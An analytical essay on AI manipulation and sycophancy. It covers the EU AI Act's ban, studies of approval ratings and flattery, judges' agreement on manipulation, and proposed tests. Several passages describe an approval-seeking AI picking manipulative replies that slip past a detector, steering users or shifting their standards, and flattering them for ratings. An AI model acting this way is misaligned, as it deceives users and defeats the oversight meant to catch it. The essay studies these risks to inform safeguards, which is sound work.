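The commenter who gave the pony example thinks Herd's AI would find ways around the user's veto. It might steer the user away from asking the awkward question, or arrange for somebody else to ask it. It might even commit in advance to a less alarming plan, so that an honest answer would cause no concern. It wouldn't need to lie to do any of this, only to find behaviour that gets it more ponies and doesn't look like manipulation to whoever is checking.

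A very accurate detector can fail against such a search. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 possible replies, of which 1,000 are manipulative, and a detector trained on human judgments catches 99% of those. The detector lets through ten manipulative replies along with the 9,000 honest ones. If the AI picks at random from the replies that pass, it will manipulate the user about once in 900 conversations. If it picks the most persuasive reply, and the ten manipulative ones are more persuasive than the rest, it will manipulate the user every time.

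The second assumption often fails for current models. In Google DeepMind's experiments, adding familiar manipulative tactics frequently did not make an AI more persuasive. The danger is greater with an AI that can discover tactics nobody has named, because people could not have labelled examples of them.

Herd answers that his AI would not try to get past the detector, because it would sincerely want to avoid manipulating the user and would use all its intelligence to do so. This is a good answer if following instructions is the AI's strongest motive. Herd admits that training an AI this way isn't easy, and would be harder still if the AI pursued values of its own. The other commenter expects current training methods to produce AIs that also want positive feedback for its own sake. Such an AI would have a reason to please its judges whether or not it had treated them well.

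Even a perfect prediction of people's judgments would offer little protection if, as Byrnes fears, the AI gradually changed what they approve of.

### How the law manages without a definition

Legislators have already banned some manipulation by AI without defining it. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain, the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

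1. Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. In the guidelines, the Commission describes purposefully manipulative ones as those designed or objectively aiming to influence people "in a manner that undermines their individual autonomy and free choices". Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because people give it good feedback when it uses them. The ban does not apply to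 incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

The ban can also cover influence that people notice but cannot resist, which defining manipulation as hidden influence would leave out. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. The adviser who chooses four of ten true considerations might be doing that, but would break the law only if the other conditions were also met.

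In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised a draft of the Act for leaving its main terms undefined. They proposed identifying manipulative systems by three of the features that Carroll, Chan and colleagues had used: incentives, intent and covertness. They also wanted the law to protect preferences as well as behaviour, because an AI could change what someone wants now and affect what they do much later. The Act's final wording still refers to behaviour and decisions. An AI that slowly changed what a whole society wanted might therefore escape the ban, because it would be hard to trace any particular harmful decision to the AI.

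Their definition of an informed decision is less helpful. It requires that the person understands the matter, has accurate information, understands the AI's influence and has not been manipulated. But the Act uses informed decisions to help determine which manipulation to ban, so using this definition would make the test circular.

### One quarrel under four tests

Suppose Nora missed her sister's wedding after a quarrel and is thinking of apologising. She asks a chatbot who was in the right. Its developers trained it on users' ratings, and because people like agreement, it learned to agree with them. It tells her she was right to protect herself and dwells on her sister's unkind remarks, which Nora has described accurately. It ignores the two apologies Nora says her sister has already made. Nora decides not to apologise, and the sisters stop speaking.

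A fourth test is the definition of manipulation in Anthropic's constitution, which counts exploiting people's psychological weaknesses as illegitimate.

| Test | What matters | Nora's case |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a), read by itself | Technique, impaired decision and significant harm | Probably allowed, unless losing touch with a sister is a significant harm |
| The Commission's guidelines | The same conditions, but no human need intend the manipulation | The technique may qualify, since the chatbot learned it from feedback, but the harm is still in doubt |
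| Franklin and colleagues | Incentive, apparent planning and low awareness | Unclear, because the chatbot may be seeking her approval and have no plan to change her mind |
| Anthropic's constitution | Whether the means are illegitimate and bypass her reason | Probably forbidden, because the answer exploits her wish to hear that she was right |

The tests give different results mainly because they serve different purposes. A company can tell its own chatbot to avoid flattery, while a legislature that threatens huge fines has reason to limit its ban to cases of serious harm. The Commission says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly for this reason. But each test also contains a term that somebody has to interpret, such as "significant", "undermines" or "illegitimate".

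The law can tolerate such terms because someone decides each case. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that applying Article 5 always requires assessing the specific situation. Officials usually review a case afterwards, with evidence from both sides, and the chatbot has not been advising them about it. An AI that relies on its user's approval has a much worse judge. Nora would be deciding whether the chatbot had treated her fairly just after it told her she was right, and she might well give it a thumbs up.

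### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what people approve of in practice. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values or what they did next. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the remaining 110,000.

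Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

In these conversations, Claude agreed too readily more often than it invented things, which it seldom did. For example, it told people that their suspicions of being watched were "CONFIRMED". It also called users' partners "toxic" and wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Users usually asked for these judgments and messages, and seldom objected to them.

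Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of potential. Where the transcript suggested that harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the type of harm. Users who had acted against their values on the AI's advice, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, gave far fewer thumbs up than average, while users who had adopted false beliefs gave more.

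The first of these results partly follows from the method, because the researchers often identified such actions by the user's regret. The second shows that approval is a weak safeguard. People can complain about a message that "wasn't me", but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks the AI has helped them see the truth.

These data don't show that users prefer disempowering answers to better ones. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may also not be typical users. The human check on the classifications was limited too, since the researchers compared them with one person's labels for 50 conversations. The AI chose the same severity level as that person in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% is less impressive than it looks because there were only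 four levels, so random guesses would come within one level 62.5% of the time if the labels were evenly spread.

Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, an AI that predicts which answer people would prefer. In a further, more reassuring test, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to pick the best answer. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The answers it picked were about as disempowering as the full set, so training on its preferences might not make the problem worse, but wouldn't remove it either.

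### Why people like flattery

Experiments can compare different answers to the same problem, which Sharma and colleagues could not do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three such experiments with 2,405 Americans (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI's answer that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 participants talked to a supportive or a critical AI about a real dispute of their own.

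After a supportive answer, people rated themselves 25% to 62% higher on how right they had been than after a critical one, and they were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the supportive answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the two experiments that compared them directly, they were 13% more willing to return to the supportive AI. Some called that AI "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their own view.

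Telling people that an answer came from an AI didn't protect them either. They trusted it less than an identical answer attributed to a person, but it influenced them just as much. So a label that only identifies the speaker as an AI may make people more suspicious without making them harder to flatter.

The supportive answers were not necessarily manipulative, because some people in Nora's position may have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues used the online community's verdict as a standard for the imaginary disputes, but had no such verdict on the real ones. They also had no neutral answer for comparison, so the ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. They did try neutral answers, but people often took them as support.

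*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports results more favorable to human judgment. Participants saw answers ranging from critical, through neutral and affirming, to extremely flattering, and they noticed the increase in flattery. Their ratings rose from the critical answers to the neutral or affirming ones, then fell once the flattery became obvious. In most conditions, they also found the most flattering answers less warm.

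The two studies are compatible, since people can enjoy support and still dislike fawning. Together they suggest that an AI rewarded only for approval would learn to avoid flattery that people notice but keep flattery that they mistake for good judgment. Avoiding noticeable flattery is useful, because gross flattery can do a lot of damage. But it might also make the AI harder to catch, since users would have fewer obvious signs that it was trying to please them.

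### Whether judges agree with each other

Outside judges would avoid Nora's problem, but they don't always agree. Researchers usually measure agreement with a score that corrects for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), pairs of online workers read conversations between AI agents and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether one agent had tried to persuade another. They gave the same answers 68% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 56%. Their agreement was therefore 12 points above chance out of a possible 44, which gives a score of 0.27.

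Students who labelled conversations as manipulative or not did better for both *MentalManip* (2024) and *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025). In *CLAIM* (2025), the researchers labelled manipulative techniques in courtroom dialogues. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) had two trained people rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how manipulative an AI had been. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), the three researchers looked for flattery and other bad habits in chats about creative work.

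Two other studies gave their judges a more definite task. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people checked whether companion chatbots used named tactics, such as playing on the fear of missing out, when a user tried to leave. In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), two graduate students used a fixed set of labels to classify how speakers manipulated information, and they could see all the background evidence.

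| Study | What people judged | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* | Whether an AI was too agreeable | 0.11 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | What AI agents did to influence each other | 0.27 |
| *CLAIM* | Which manipulative techniques appeared | 0.41 |
| *SELF-PERCEPT* | Whether a conversation was manipulative | 0.43 |
| *MentalManip* | Whether a conversation was manipulative | 0.60 |
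| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | How manipulative an AI was, from 1 to 5 | 0.61 |
| *What People Choose Not to Say* | How speakers manipulated information, with full evidence | 0.78 |
| *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | Which named tactics a chatbot used | 0.91 to 1 |

The studies used different materials and slightly different formulas, so small differences between the scores mean little. The lowest score also exaggerates the disagreement, because all three researchers saw flattery often, and when nearly every answer is yes, chance alone produces a lot of agreement. Still, people seem to agree much more about whether a chatbot used a named tactic than about whether it was manipulative or too agreeable overall. One would expect this if manipulation is a cluster of features that people weigh differently.

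This complicates the plan to have an AI ask about doubtful cases, because its judges probably disagree most about those cases. More judges would help if the disagreement came from carelessness. If each of five people independently had a 70% chance of being right, their majority would be right 84% of the time. But if one judge objects to all emotional appeals and another only to false ones, adding judges only shows which view is more popular. And if the same AI has flattered all the judges, they may all make the same mistake.

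AI judges are more consistent than human judges, but they don't yet reproduce human judgments closely. *CogManip* (2026) compared an AI's manipulation scores with human scores for 1,680 conversations and found a correlation of 0.459 after adjusting for differences in how people used the scale. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the AI judge is reliable, but it means that the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variation. The people also disagreed among themselves, which may explain part of the gap.

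### Approval and consent as safeguards

Human approval is a useful safeguard against harm that people notice. Users who regretted sending messages an AI had written gave it bad ratings, and an AI that learned from those ratings might write fewer such messages. But approval fails when influence has changed the standard by which people judge it, and an AI that seeks approval then has a reason to exert more of that influence.

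Consent has a similar weakness. The users in the Claude study mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, so a rule requiring consent would have allowed many of these responses. But someone who asks whether her partner is treating her badly has agreed to hear an opinion, not whichever opinion she will like best. Her consent would mean more if the AI first told her that it tends to agree with people and has heard only her side, though Cheng and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such a warning would be enough.

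A better arrangement would separate the people who judge an AI from the people it is trying to help. The judges could read Nora's conversation, with her sister's apologies in view, and say which named tactics the chatbot had used. They could also ask Nora about it some months later. Developers would then train the AI on the judges' opinions and give less weight to the thumbs up Nora gave at the time. This would not settle what manipulation is, and someone would have to choose the judges, but it would use human judgment where the evidence suggests it is most reliable.

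### What would vindicate reliance on judgment

Researchers could test this arrangement by making an AI search hard for replies that get past a detector. They would train the detector on human judgments, generate candidate replies to each question, and send the most persuasive one that the detector allowed. They would increase the number of candidates per question from one to 1,000. People who had never used the AI, but knew everything relevant that it knew, would then judge the chosen replies.

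Suppose these judges objected to 3% of the replies when there was only one candidate. If they still objected to about 3% when there were 1,000, and this held for more capable models, Herd's confidence would look justified. If the figure rose to 20% while the detector showed no change, the AI would have found objectionable replies that the detector missed. About 750 replies at each setting would be enough to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%.

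Byrnes's worry about changing standards would take years to test. Researchers could show the same set of conversations every year to people who use an AI heavily and to similar people who hardly use one. If heavy users became steadily more tolerant of the AI's influence while the others didn't, the AI would probably be changing the judgment meant to restrain it. If the two groups kept agreeing, that would be good evidence against such a change. The test would work only while researchers could still find enough people who hardly used the AI.
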